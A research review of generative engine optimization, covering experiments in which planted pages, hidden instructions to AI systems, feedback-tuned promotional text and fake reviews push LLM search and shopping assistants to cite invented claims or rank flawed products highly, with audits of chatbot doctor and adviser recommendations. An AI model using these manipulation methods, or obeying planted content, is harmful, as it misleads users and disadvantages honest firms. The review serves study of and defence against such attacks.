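These pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find, so the researchers told the search engines to look at their website. They avoided this limitation once, by using two real pages about their laboratory that already ranked in the top five results for the laboratory's name. A footnote on one page claimed that that page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the claim, and Bing and Perplexity often left out the laboratory's main website. Microsoft added protections to Bing after the researchers reported their results in March 2024, so the rates describe an earlier version of the system.

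### Rewriting without knowing the question

Bagga and colleagues built E-GEO, a collection of 13,746 shopping requests adapted from a Reddit forum about durable products, each with ten Amazon listings. For 2,000 of the requests, they rewrote one random listing without reference to the request, because a seller can't know exactly what future buyers will ask. Five models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) ranked all ten listings before and after the rewrite. A random listing starts in position 5.5 on average, so the mean change can't exceed 4.5 places in either direction.

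Common advice on writing listings mostly failed to raise their rank. GPT-4.1 rewrote listings in fifteen styles, and only four did at least as well as a one-sentence request to make the product rank higher, which itself lowered the rank by 0.03 places. An authoritative tone lowered the average rank on all five models. Advertising language lowered it by between 1.2 and 2.3 places, perhaps partly because the ranking models had instructions to mark down manipulative descriptions. Turning the listing into a short story, a style included because it was expected to fail, lowered the rank by about 4.4 places, close to the worst possible result.

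They then automated the search for better instructions. A model repeatedly revised the rewriting instructions using results from four ranking models, with GPT-5 and Claude held out to test whether the results carried over to other models. The fifteen starting points had little in common, but the final instructions converged on one strategy: match the words buyers are likely to use, include relevant keywords, make the text easy to scan, and keep the facts. Results improved in 63 of the 75 combinations of instruction and ranking model. Three volunteers checked 100 of the rewrites and gave them an average of 91.1 out of 100 for faithfulness to the original listing.

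This is stronger evidence that a common strategy exists than that it helps a seller much. The largest improvements came from repairing instructions that had started out terrible. On GPT-5, only four of the fifteen final instructions produced any average gain, and the best gained 0.11 places. Llama was easier to influence, with fourteen of the fifteen producing gains, up to 0.67 places. No optimized instruction gained more than 0.29 places with GPT-4.1. Giving GPT-5 the one-sentence request would have helped a seller more, since it gained 0.56 places averaged over the five ranking models.

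### Rewriting for a known question

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, report far larger effects. They collected 200 products in each of 15 categories and took the ten items that Amazon's search returned for each product. They always chose the last of the ten as the item to promote. Without any changes, it never reached the top five, because the models largely kept Amazon's order.

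The CORE method adds text to the last item's listing. In its main form, one model drafts the text, the target model ranks the ten items, and the first model revises its draft based on the result. This repeats until the ranking is close enough to the desired one or the attempts run out. With the most effective kind of text, the item reached the top five in 91.4% of trials, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%. These figures are averages across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3.

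GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded more to reasoned comparisons of the products, while Gemini and Grok responded more to text written like a customer review. Strings of meaningless characters also had some effect, but a simple check for unnatural language would catch them.

Jin and colleagues could usually move a listing from last place to first, while Bagga and colleagues could barely move one, because CORE had more information and fewer constraints. CORE's text is written for a known question and a known set of rivals, and it is revised using feedback from the model it is meant to influence. It can also include invented claims, and the review-style text describes a purchase that nobody made. In E-GEO, the rewriting model never saw the request and had to keep to the facts, and the researchers used feedback from the ranking models only to improve its general instructions, not to revise a particular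 listing.

The Denver adviser would be somewhere in between. She can guess that people will ask for the best adviser in Denver and test her page on a chatbot repeatedly. But she can't keep the other candidates fixed, and a real search may return a different set tomorrow. CORE's success rates are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of the results she would get.

### Recommending the wrong product

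Promoting a product does little harm if the product suits the buyer, so *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether optimization leads to bad recommendations. The researchers wrote 600 shopping requests with requirements that a product either meets or doesn't, covering six kinds of product, including baby monitors, office chairs and meeting-transcription software. For each request, they chose three products that were not the best answer and rewrote one seller-controlled page about one of them at a time, leaving the other sources truthful. For example, a seller's page might claim that the cheapest plan includes a certain login feature, while a pricing page in the same input shows that it doesn't.

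They tried 22 kinds of misleading rewrite. The table averages the eight most realistic, which include one-sided comparisons and fake independent buyer's guides. In each cell, the first number is for a truthful rewrite and the second for a misleading one.

| Model | Flawed product is in the top three | First choice breaks a requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% → 79.6% | 16.9% → 75.6% |
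| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% → 78.3% | 24.2% → 83.7% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% → 90.9% | 41.1% → 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% → 72.6% | 23.0% → 73.4% |

The largest rise for any single kind of rewrite was 83.2 percentage points, on Devstral.

The truthful rewrite is the most useful part of the design because it isolates the effect of presentation. It followed the same ten-line template as the misleading pages and was nearly the same length, yet it raised a product's chance of reaching the top three by no more than 2.3 points over the original page. The misleading pages' effect therefore came mainly from their false claims, omitted drawbacks and imitation evidence.

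Commands to the model weren't necessary either. On Gemma, a selective comparison that left out the product's drawback put that product in the top three 84.0% of the time, compared with 76.3% for a page with instructions for AI systems. Gemma's top three still contained a best answer in 67.9% of cases, down from 71.2%, so the flawed product usually appeared alongside a good one, often ranked above it.

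The models often failed to use contrary evidence they were given. Gemma placed the flawed product in the top three 92.8% of the time when its answer overlooked the flaw, and still did so 58.6% of the time when its answer recognized the flaw.

GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading pages and made the reference judgements about which products met the requirements, though people checked the judgements for 60 cases. The rates exceed the 0.5 assumed for optimizers in the theory's worked example, but they can't simply replace it because they apply to products that were already on a shortlist and faced rivals that had not optimized.

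### Famous names and claims that resemble evidence

An unknown firm is also at a disadvantage when its product is otherwise equal to a well-known brand's. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. The models chose the well-known brand in all 670 trials. They also chose it every time for USB cables and batteries.

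Modest differences between the products could outweigh this preference. In two-product comparisons, an invented brand rated 0.1 stars higher won 64.3% of the time. Chu and Hou interpolated a break-even point of 0.075 stars. A price cut of 7.3%, or 1.6 times as many reviews, had the same effect.

But the results behind this average varied widely between models. With the 0.1-star advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 83% on Gemini, but only 22% on Claude. Even with larger rating advantages, its win rate on Claude levelled off at 42.5%, so the known brand still won most of the time.

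Chu and Hou conclude that a brand name works as a tiebreaker. A careful buyer might break the tie the same way, because a known brand has a record that a list of specifications leaves out, but such a small advantage is easy to fake.

Chu and Hou kept the specifications equal and added persuasive text to the invented brand. With made-up claims of dermatologists' involvement and a successful clinical trial, the brand won 73.3% of comparisons, against a baseline of about 4%. It won 50.7% with claims about satisfied users, but only 11.6% with warnings of limited stock. They calculated that the made-up medical support was worth as much as 0.17 stars.

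More extravagant medical claims raised the invented brand's success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 68.8% to 92.5% but cut it on Claude from 55.0% to 8.8%. Someone writing for several chatbots at once would therefore have to compromise.

The experiments are more consistent once we separate claims of authority from an authoritative tone. Tone helped a little in Aggarwal and colleagues' test and did harm in E-GEO. Text that resembles evidence, such as quotations, statistics, trial results and reviews, did well in several different set-ups. An adviser probably gains little by writing more confidently but may gain a lot by citing an award. None of these experiments required a model to check whether such an award exists.

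### When every candidate optimizes

Most experiments alter one candidate, but three also altered several at once. Aggarwal and colleagues optimized all five sources. When they added references to every page, the page Google ranked first lost 30.3% of its visibility and the page ranked fifth gained 115.1%. They saw this as a benefit to small websites that struggle in ordinary search. But the shares of an answer add up to 100%, so one page can only gain what others lose. The experiment did not measure whether the fifth page deserved more visibility, so it does not show whether users benefit.

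Nestaas and colleagues tested four competing fictitious products and varied how many carried hidden instructions. Each product's owner had a reason to attack whether or not the others did, but the products did worse overall as the number of attacks grew. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend any product when there were several attacks.

Chu and Hou let one, three, six or all nine of their invented brands use the same sort of medical claim, while the known brand kept a neutral description. They define the gain from optimizing, when k brands do it, as

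gain = P(recommended if the brand optimizes) − P(recommended if it doesn't)

| Invented brands that optimize | Known brand's share of recommendations | Gain per optimizing brand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | |
| 1 | 19.8% | 0.802 |
| 3 | 55.0% | 0.150 |
| 6 | 75.4% | 0.041 |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.007 |

In 1,414 trials, invented brands that did not optimize while others did were never recommended. Each optimizer's average gain is therefore the share of recommendations that the known brand loses, divided by the number of optimizers. With nine optimizers, the known brand keeps a share of 0.938, so the average gain is (1 − 0.938)/9, or about 0.007. Once every challenger makes the same kind of claim, the claim no longer distinguishes any of them, and the models mostly recommend the known brand again.

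The invented brands got 0.007 when all of them optimized and nothing when none did, a tiny improvement. Chu and Hou call this a prisoner's dilemma, but it is one for the optimizers only if a campaign costs more than that improvement is worth, which it easily might. The known brand recovers almost everything without doing anything. This suggests that an established adviser has less to fear from many optimizers than from one, at least if they all make similar claims.

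### Choosing a doctor

Experiments on products are a doubtful guide to how models choose among people. The experiment closest to the adviser's case is Gillani and Baig's (2026) *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, which had seven models choose among five invented family doctors on behalf of a patient. It used 3,024 sets of profiles and obtained 40,068 usable responses, including repeats under altered conditions. If the profiles made no difference, each doctor would have a 20% chance of being chosen. In real directories, highly rated doctors may also have more reviews or higher fees. The experiment varied each attribute at random and independently of the others, so a difference in choice rates between two values of an attribute measures the effect of that attribute alone.

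| Change in the profile | Effect on the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 |
| Rating of 4.3 instead of 3.9 | +8.1 |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +3.8 |
| 28 years in practice instead of 8 | +2.1 |
| University hospital instead of independent practice | +0.3 (no clear effect) |
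| Woman's name instead of a man's | +2.5 |
| South Asian name instead of a White one | +2.9 |
| Hispanic name instead of a White one | +2.8 |
| Black name instead of a White one | +1.3 |
| Fifth in the list instead of first | −6.2 |

Ratings affect the models' choice most, especially near the top of the scale. Raising a rating from 3.9 to 4.3 adds 8.1 points, and going from 4.3 to 4.7 adds another 23.3. Gillani and Baig calculate that the full increase is worth as much as a $157 reduction in the fee, though this extrapolates beyond the $100 range they tested. The figure was $366 for a patient new in town and $47 for an uninsured one, so the models did adapt their choice to the person asking.

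These models' recommendations largely pass along an older reputation signal, the star rating. A doctor who buys fake reviews to raise her rating would probably also be chosen more often by the chatbot, even if she wrote nothing aimed at it. The ratings on the profiles came from patients, who can judge a doctor's manner more easily than her clinical skill.

The effects of names are small and run opposite to the discrimination found in experiments with human employers. They are also hard to interpret, because different names meant to signal the same gender and ethnicity led to different results, so some of the effect comes from the particular names. Although list position has no bearing on a doctor's merit, being listed fifth reduced a doctor's chance of being chosen by more than any of the name effects in the table.

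Patients would not have learned about these influences from the one- or two-sentence reason each model gave with its choice. Depending on the model, 57% to 91% of the reasons mentioned the rating and 42% to 56% mentioned the fee. At most 0.03% mentioned gender, at most 0.03% mentioned ethnicity, and at most 4% mentioned position. Reasons this short have little room for minor factors, so omitting them need not be misleading in any single case. But a doctor can't learn from the reasons why she loses out in thousands of cases.

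The main panel has seven small or older models: six open models with roughly three to eight billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini. Gillani and Baig also tested four newer Claude models, including Claude Fable 5, on 50 sets of profiles each. Ratings affected these models' choices at least as much as the main panel's. The newer models chose doctors rated 4.7 between 39% and 43% of the time, and those rated 3.9 at most 1% of the time. They also chose doctors with East Asian names 31% to 36% of the time, compared with 12% to 19% for White names, a gap that does not appear in the main panel. Fifty sets are too few to establish such a difference, and the researchers collected these answers through a coding tool under less controlled conditions.

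### What a fixed set of candidates leaves out

In nearly all of these experiments, the altered page is already in front of the model. Leaving aside names that come from model memory, a firm's chance of a recommendation through its own page is

P(recommended) = P(page reaches the model) × P(recommended, given that it does)

Laboratory experiments measure how often a page gets a firm into the answer once the model has read it. If a misleading page does this 80% of the time but reaches the model in only 5% of searches, the firm appears in 4% of answers. Finding out whether new pages reach the model requires tests on the live web.

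Chu and Hou give a small demonstration of how much the first factor can matter. They added a simple retrieval step that compared each product's text with the user's request and passed the closest five of the ten to the model. The well-known skincare brand, which had won every trial at equal specifications, ranked 8.5th on average for closeness and never reached the model. Its share of recommendations fell from 100% to zero, then returned to 100% when the retrieval step passed on all ten products. Commercial systems use more elaborate retrieval, so the size of the drop means little, but the result shows that a model's strong preference for a firm doesn't help if the system filters out the firm's page.

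Text that persuades the model does not necessarily help a page get retrieved. In the same test, the made-up medical claims hardly changed how closely a product's text matched the request. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* warns that rewriting a page for the final answer can harm its retrieval. Kong and colleagues note that some newer test systems run their own retrieval and reranking over a stored collection of web pages, so a rewritten page has to compete at every stage.

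A model has also learned nothing in training about an invented candidate, such as a fictitious skincare brand, and no independent page contradicts the brand's claims unless the researchers supply one. A real candidate like the Denver adviser has an entry in the official register and former clients who may have written about her. Such outside evidence might make false claims less effective, although in SafeGEO the truthful sources in the input often failed to prevent a bad recommendation.

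Many of the models tested are also out of date. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus belong to earlier generations, and none of the full-scale experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026. Newer models are not necessarily resistant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most resistant of the four models in SafeGEO, but misleading pages still got flawed products into its top three 72.6% of the time.

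Gillani and Baig have prepared a test of how well findings carry over to newer models. They used the 50 sets that each of the four Claude models completed to forecast how often that model would choose each doctor across all 3,024 sets. They archived these forecasts before anyone had run the full experiment on those models, and it had still not been run when they published.

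## Field experiments: planting pages on the live web

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his own website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. Some of the others on the list were real reporters who had let him use their names, and he made up the rest. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours.

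Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that Google copied Germain's text almost word for word, both in the Gemini app and in AI Overviews. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, either because it was better at filtering out such claims or because it was slower to pick up the page. Germain also published a list of invented traffic officers famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview named two.

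Germain's pages had to get through crawling, retrieval and selection without help, unlike those in most laboratory experiments. But he tested only two pages, and he doesn't say how many times he asked or how many answers were wrong.

The hot dog ranking didn't last, either. When Gizmodo asked later, Google returned an AI Overview stating that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. After follow-up questions, ChatGPT traced the story to one misleading or humorous source. By then Germain had exposed his own hoax on the BBC, so we can't tell how long the ranking would have lasted otherwise.

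### Data voids

Gizmodo notes that there was almost no public search interest in hot-dog-eating tech journalists. The question was a data void, meaning that the web held so little on it that one new page could supply the answer. A planted page is then likely to reach the model because the search has nothing better to return, and likely to shape the answer because the model has no other account to compare it with.

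In a 2019 report, Golebiewski and boyd described data voids in ordinary search engines and listed five ways to exploit them: breaking news, newly coined terms, terms that have fallen out of use, unusual phrasings of a familiar idea, and loaded questions such as those about conspiracies. A reader can see on a results page that everything comes from obscure blogs, but a chatbot's fluent answer hides this.

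In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots pick up a single planted page. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as an explanation of why small aircraft at an air show are always red, and published one page about each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. Of the 504 answers, 31% cited the planted page, used its content or listed it as a source. Nearly all of these were citations.

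The result depended heavily on where the page was.

| Site that hosted the page | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than six years old, indexed automatically | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New, submitted to Google by hand | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Germain's personal website probably had some of the advantages of the first row. Following GEO advice mattered much less. Forty-six of the pages had features it recommends, including statistics, citations and an early summary, and ten had none of them. The features made no detectable difference, although the experiment could rule out only a doubling or halving of the odds of success, not a smaller effect.

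Users could do little to protect themselves, since neither the chatbot they chose nor the tone of their question clearly affected whether the manipulation succeeded. Among the 149 answers that cited or used planted content, 73% gave no warning about it. Warnings appeared in about 41% of the answers to sceptical questions, compared with 16% for neutral ones.

Every question in this experiment contained the invented term or claim. Guerra and colleagues assume that the user has already heard about it from someone, for example in a parents' forum post praising a made-up supplement. They tested the equivalent of "Is this supplement safe?" rather than "Which supplements are safe?" A client who asks a chatbot about an award that the Denver adviser invented would be in a similar position, but one who asks for the best adviser in Denver would not, because many other pages answer that question.

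### Which sites AI search cites, and who can post on them

An adviser who can post on sites that AI search already cites doesn't have to wait for it to find her own website. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tried to identify those sites by putting 120 questions to ten AI search platforms (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese ones). The questions covered product recommendations, technical documentation, news, and experiences or opinions. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites.

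A few sites received a large share of the citations. The twenty most-cited sites accounted for 20.5% of the citations on DeepSeek and 70.8% on Baidu's Wenxin. For product recommendations, the closest of the four categories to our adviser's case, the top twenty accounted for 38.5% on ChatGPT and 48.2% on Google AI.

The favoured sites differ by platform. Reddit came first on Google AI and Grok, YouTube on Perplexity, and Wikipedia on ChatGPT. Some platforms also favour their owner's other sites. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao took 25.9% of its citations from ByteDance sites, 13.5 times the share those sites received on the other platforms. Someone who wants to appear on every platform therefore has to post on several sites.

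On average, ordinary users can publish on about 13 of the twenty sites a platform cites most. Liu and colleagues tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Opening an account was fairly easy on 19 of them, and 18 had either no visible review or one that took minutes.

Posting was harder on some sites. On Reddit, new users need karma, which are points earned from other users' votes, and communities often delete posts. Yahoo publishes only material from media partners. The site that Google AI and Grok cite most is therefore one of the harder ones to post on. Because Liu and colleagues counted websites, not authors, a citation to YouTube may lead to a broadcaster's video as easily as to an anonymous one.

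### Planted articles

In April 2026 Liu and colleagues published articles on three topics and looked for them in the answers of all ten AI search platforms. The first was an invented concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol" for spacecraft fuel tanks. The second was an opinion on a question people already discuss, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The third was an invented product, a split ergonomic keyboard. They published one article per topic on each of nine publishing platforms, 27 articles in all.

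Each article contained markers, distinctive invented phrases or numbers that show when an answer has drawn on it. The keyboard article, for example, claimed a 62.3% reduction in wrist pressure, according to a laboratory that doesn't exist. The researchers checked beforehand that the markers did not already appear in AI answers or web searches. They then asked five questions about each topic every day for a week, and reported two rates:

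cite rate = responses that cite at least one planted article / all responses

marker rate = responses that contain at least one marker / all responses

Eight of the ten platforms cited the invented concept within seven days. The exceptions were DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

The size of the effect depends on which responses are counted. Over the whole week and all three topics, 176 of 1,004 responses (17.5%) cited a planted article. The paper also reports a cite rate of 62.9% for the invented concept, but that figure excludes platforms that never cited the concept and, for the others, all responses before the day of their first citation. It therefore measures how often a platform cites an article once it has started citing it, not the chance that a new article will be cited.

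| Topic | Platforms that cited it | Cite rate after first citation | Marker rate after first citation | Approximate cite rate over all responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% (129 of 205) | 32.2% | 39% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% (16 of 85) | 3.5% | 5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.5% (31 of 85) | 4.7% | 9% |

The last column is calculated as if the 1,004 responses were divided equally among the topics. Counting only responses after a platform's first citation, the keyboard's cite rate is more than half that of the invented concept. Over all responses it is less than a quarter, because seven platforms never cited the keyboard. ChatGPT, one of the seven, did cite the invented concept in 35% of its responses after the first citation, compared with 94% for Grok.

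A response can also cite an article without drawing much from it. After first citation, 31 responses cited a keyboard article, but only four of them repeated one of its markers. Perplexity cited the articles on the invented concept in 13 responses and never repeated a marker.

Competition from existing pages is a plausible reason for the weaker results. Many articles already discuss the future of programming jobs, and a question about which keyboard to buy brings up real keyboards even if the one on the planted page is new. But the questions also differed in subject and type, so Liu and colleagues don't attribute the drop to any single cause.

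They then tried ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a bookstore, a theme park and a television show. They posted about each one once on YouTube and once on each of the Chinese sites Sohu and CSDN. Nine of the ten topics produced a citation or a marker within a week. Across all 2,100 responses, the cite rate was 32.4% and the marker rate was 28.8%. Because these rates cover all responses, they should be compared with 17.5% rather than 62.9%. The snack shop reached a cite rate of 51%.

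This result may be less encouraging for small businesses that want attention than it looks, because the questions were probably easy. The one failure was an aroma storage box, and Liu and colleagues suspect that AI search misread or rewrote its name. That suggests the questions named their subjects, unlike a visitor's question about where to get a good snack.

### Choosing a site, posting more and deleting

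Liu and colleagues tested whether the site matters by writing five pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure and length but made conflicting claims. One went on a publishing platform that AI search often cites and the other on one it rarely or never cites. In all five pairs, the article on the favoured platform showed up first. The researchers then added posts on the other side to try to get one into an answer. This took 20 posts in the best case, but in the worst, 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site produced no citation within a week.

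The number 20 isn't a fixed ratio, since the destinations, platforms and waiting times all varied. Still, the result agrees with Guerra and colleagues' finding that a page on a new, unsubmitted website has no effect. The Denver adviser would probably do better with one article on an established site than with dozens on a new site of her own.

Posting more articles on the same favoured site was associated with more citations in total but fewer per article. One article on Sohu received 24 citations across the ten AI search platforms, while 20 articles received 128, or about six each. The experiment used a different invented gadget for each number of articles, so some of the difference may come from the gadgets. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles.

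The researchers deleted the original 27 articles after 11 days and kept questioning the chatbots for another four days. Citations fell but didn't stop. Doubao kept citing the deleted articles about the invented concept until the experiment ended. Citations for the keyboard disappeared from Qwen but appeared on Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao. Cached copies or slow updates to the search index could explain this. Getting a false article about a firm removed may therefore not correct the chatbots' answers straight away.

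### A $14 campaign

Some companies will do the posting for a fee. Between January 2025 and March 2026, Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that advertised GEO services, eight in the Chinese market and five in the English-language one. Entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. The paper gives two figures for how many of the companies seed content across several platforms, three in its text and six, all of them Chinese, in its table. The survey relied on the companies' own claims and didn't test whether the services work.

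To test one vendor, the researchers invented a medical imaging technique called PedoSAT and posed as scientists who wanted more attention for a publication. They paid the vendor, which was Chinese, $14 for its cheapest option at 18:16. By 18:44 it had put 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated commercial subjects. At 19:44 Doubao cited one of the posts, from Sohu, in an answer that contained the invented markers.

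This is one purchase and one citation, on a term nobody else had ever used. It shows that the service exists and can work, but not how often it works. The price still matters for the optimizers' dilemma, in which restraint gets harder to sustain as campaigns get cheaper. Even if a campaign for a contested question needed a hundred times as many posts at the same rate, it would cost $1,400, well below the $10,000 in the example of the two advisers.

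### Why old search spam mostly fails

Much traditional search spam doesn't work on AI search. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 spam websites that each appeared in Google's top 50 results for a query. The sites used five techniques, including keyword stuffing, link farms (networks of sites that link to one another) and cloaking, which shows one page to search crawlers and another to people. The researchers sent each query to nine AI search systems three times.

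The systems kept out 99.78% of the spam. In 15.7% of cases they never ran a search. When they did, 98.2% of the spam sites failed to appear among the retrieved pages, and of those that did appear, 85.2% were missing from the final citations. The share that got through is therefore

(1 − 0.157) × (1 − 0.982) × (1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.0022

or about one attempt in 450.

Some of this protection was accidental. ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the queries, in most cases because it had misclassified the query as a statement. Rewriting the query also helped, since much spam depends on matching the user's exact words. When Chen and colleagues entered the rewritten queries into Google, 98.16% of them no longer brought up the spam site. Finally, many spam pages, such as copied news stories with illicit advertisements hidden in them, have little to do with the question and so look irrelevant to a model answering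 it.

The 99.78% figure probably overstates how much safer AI search is than Google. Every site in the collection had already succeeded on Google for that exact query, so many would have dropped out on any other search system, however well it filtered spam. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) supports this interpretation. It finds that ChatGPT cites only pages that its own search retrieved, and that this search almost never returns the same pages as Google or Bing.

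These obstacles do little to stop a page that is actually about the question. Chen and colleagues built 450 websites, each promoting a different brand of the same type of product. They divided the sites into nine groups of 50. One group got no special treatment, one used an old spam technique, and seven used techniques aimed at AI search. They then asked for product recommendations drawn only from these websites. If the techniques made no difference, each group would get about 11% of the recommendations.

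Sites with short paragraphs made up 37.5% of the sites Perplexity recommended, and sites stuffed with likely rewrites of the user's question made up 25%. Perplexity recommended none of the untreated sites or those with old-style spam. These percentages are not success rates, and they are consistent with a total of only eight recommended sites. On the open-source system Storm, untreated sites did better than sites with short paragraphs. The ChatGPT and Gemini models in the test refused to open any of the sites.

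So AI search filters out pages that don't fit the question, and an optimizer can write one that does, such as a self-ranking list.

### Contested questions

The Denver adviser's own list would still have to compete with other advisers' websites, directories and press articles.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article about a later hot dog contest that ranked her first, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He told Scientific American that this was probably because his BBC article and a few blog posts had repeated the ranking, even though the BBC article said it was untrue. If he is right, publicly debunking a claim can strengthen it in AI search, a variant of the feedback loop in which copies of an endorsement count as separate evidence.

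An established firm's stature protects its place in AI rankings better than a few blog posts would. When Chu and Hou asked three models in English for their top five brands in four skincare categories, the well-known brand they were checking appeared in every list. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) followed 102 brands and found that their visibility at the start depended mainly on their stature. Neither study tried to promote a newcomer, so the results don't rule out a newcomer gaining visibility.

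*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) used pages with real competitors. It rewrote pages that ChatGPT had retrieved but not cited, then asked 160 questions again. ChatGPT cited the rewritten pages 48% of the time and the originals 39% of the time. The rewritten pages weren't in ChatGPT's search index, so the researchers told it to fetch both versions.

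The 39% is perhaps the more interesting figure, because ChatGPT had cited none of these pages in the first round. Some would have been cited on a second try anyway, since answers vary. But telling a chatbot to read a page may well do more to get it cited than improving the text, and a firm can't give that instruction to other people's chatbots.

Kong and colleagues also supplied links to their live pages, although they used recent models and public websites. Jin and colleagues' CORE method did best, producing the top-ranked page for 66% to 76% of the invented brands on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. When ChatGPT and Grok got only a link to each brand's main page and had to open the product pages from there, CORE's share fell from 76% to 46% on ChatGPT but barely changed on Grok.

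Pairs of systems chose the same winner for only 49% to 66% of brands, so success on one system didn't reliably predict success on another. Claude, which received the same texts directly, usually ranked CORE's version last and most often put the plain original first. Because every candidate was a version of the same product, the experiment doesn't test whether rewriting can make a product outrank a better one.

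*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) uses saved search results for 225 real products and simulates adding misleading pages to them. This keeps the competition realistic, but the simulation assumes that the planted page has already reached the top ten results. Getting it there may be the hardest part when the question is contested.

Nobody has run the full experiment, and with good reason, since planting false claims about real firms can harm both the firms and their customers. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance and politics from their topics, so they have no results for financial advisers.

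A field experiment can be harmless if real firms volunteer and publish only true statements. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) proposes changing one step at a time, for example by adding an article on another site while leaving the firm's own page the same. It would also record every search, retrieved page and citation. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* plans to assign GEO advice to brands at random.

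Such a trial would also need to record each firm's place in the list. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, an answer that cited the article about the invented keyboard counted as a success even if it recommended a different keyboard.

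## Audits: what deployed chatbots recommend and whether it tracks quality

Audits can check whether the real firms and people that chatbots name are any good, which the field experiments couldn't do because they mostly promoted things that don't exist. An auditor questions a deployed system from outside, records the names it gives, and compares them with a more trustworthy source. Because the auditor plants and changes nothing, the results reflect the system's ordinary answers but show little about why it gave them.

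Ibrahim and Zaki carried out the fullest audit so far, and several figures given earlier come from it. They asked about primary care doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisory firms in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, and about restaurants in 13 of them. Each question came in five wordings, from "List a few well-regarded options" to a request to pick someone for a family member. GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced OpenAI model, answered every question on 21 August 2026, once from memory and once with web search. An older open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, answered a larger set of similar questions from memory alone. The researchers used the developers' interface instead of the ChatGPT app, where the results might differ.

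### Matching names to official registers

Ibrahim and Zaki checked recommendations of doctors, hospitals and nursing homes against Medicare's files, and recommendations of advisory firms against the Securities and Exchange Commission's register. They counted a recommendation as a match if the relevant source listed that name in the city the question mentioned. They dropped any name that fitted several entries, which excluded large firms with many offices, such as Morgan Stanley. They matched hospitals more loosely because people rarely use a hospital's full official name, so "UCLA Medical Center" could match "Ronald Reagan UCLA Medical Center".

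This method misses real doctors whose practices are in the suburbs. Accepting any address in the metropolitan area raised the share of doctors who matched by two to four percentage points. The method can also count an invented doctor as real, because a model that makes up a common name for a large city will sometimes match a real clinician.

To detect names that matched by chance, they checked the matched doctors' specialties. Every question had asked for primary care, which accounts for 13.5% of clinicians in the national file. About that share of chance matches should be in primary care, while the share among genuine recommendations should be far higher.

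| Source of the answer | Recommended doctors who match the register | Matched doctors who work in primary care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight model, from memory | 4% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, from memory | 10.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, with search | 63.9% | 97.9% |

The open-weight model's matches are no likelier to be primary care doctors than names drawn at random, so it recommended practically no real doctors. GPT-5.6 Terra did remember some. If a share g of its matches are genuine and all of those are in primary care, then

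share in primary care = g + 0.135 × (1 − g)

For answers from memory, this gives g = 0.77, so about 8% of all the doctors it named were genuine recommendations, compared with the 10.8% that matched. With search, g is 0.98, so the correction makes little difference.

Checking only whether a name exists somewhere in the country would have been a mistake. Of the doctors the open-weight model named, 80% passed that check, but when the researchers shuffled the first and last names from its answers, 69% of the resulting names also passed.

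### How many of the names are real

Search made by far the largest difference for doctors and nursing homes.

| | Matched without search | Matched with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 10.8% | 63.9% |
| Nursing homes | 32.7% | 71.2% |
| Hospitals | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Advisory firms | 44.1% | 51.8% |

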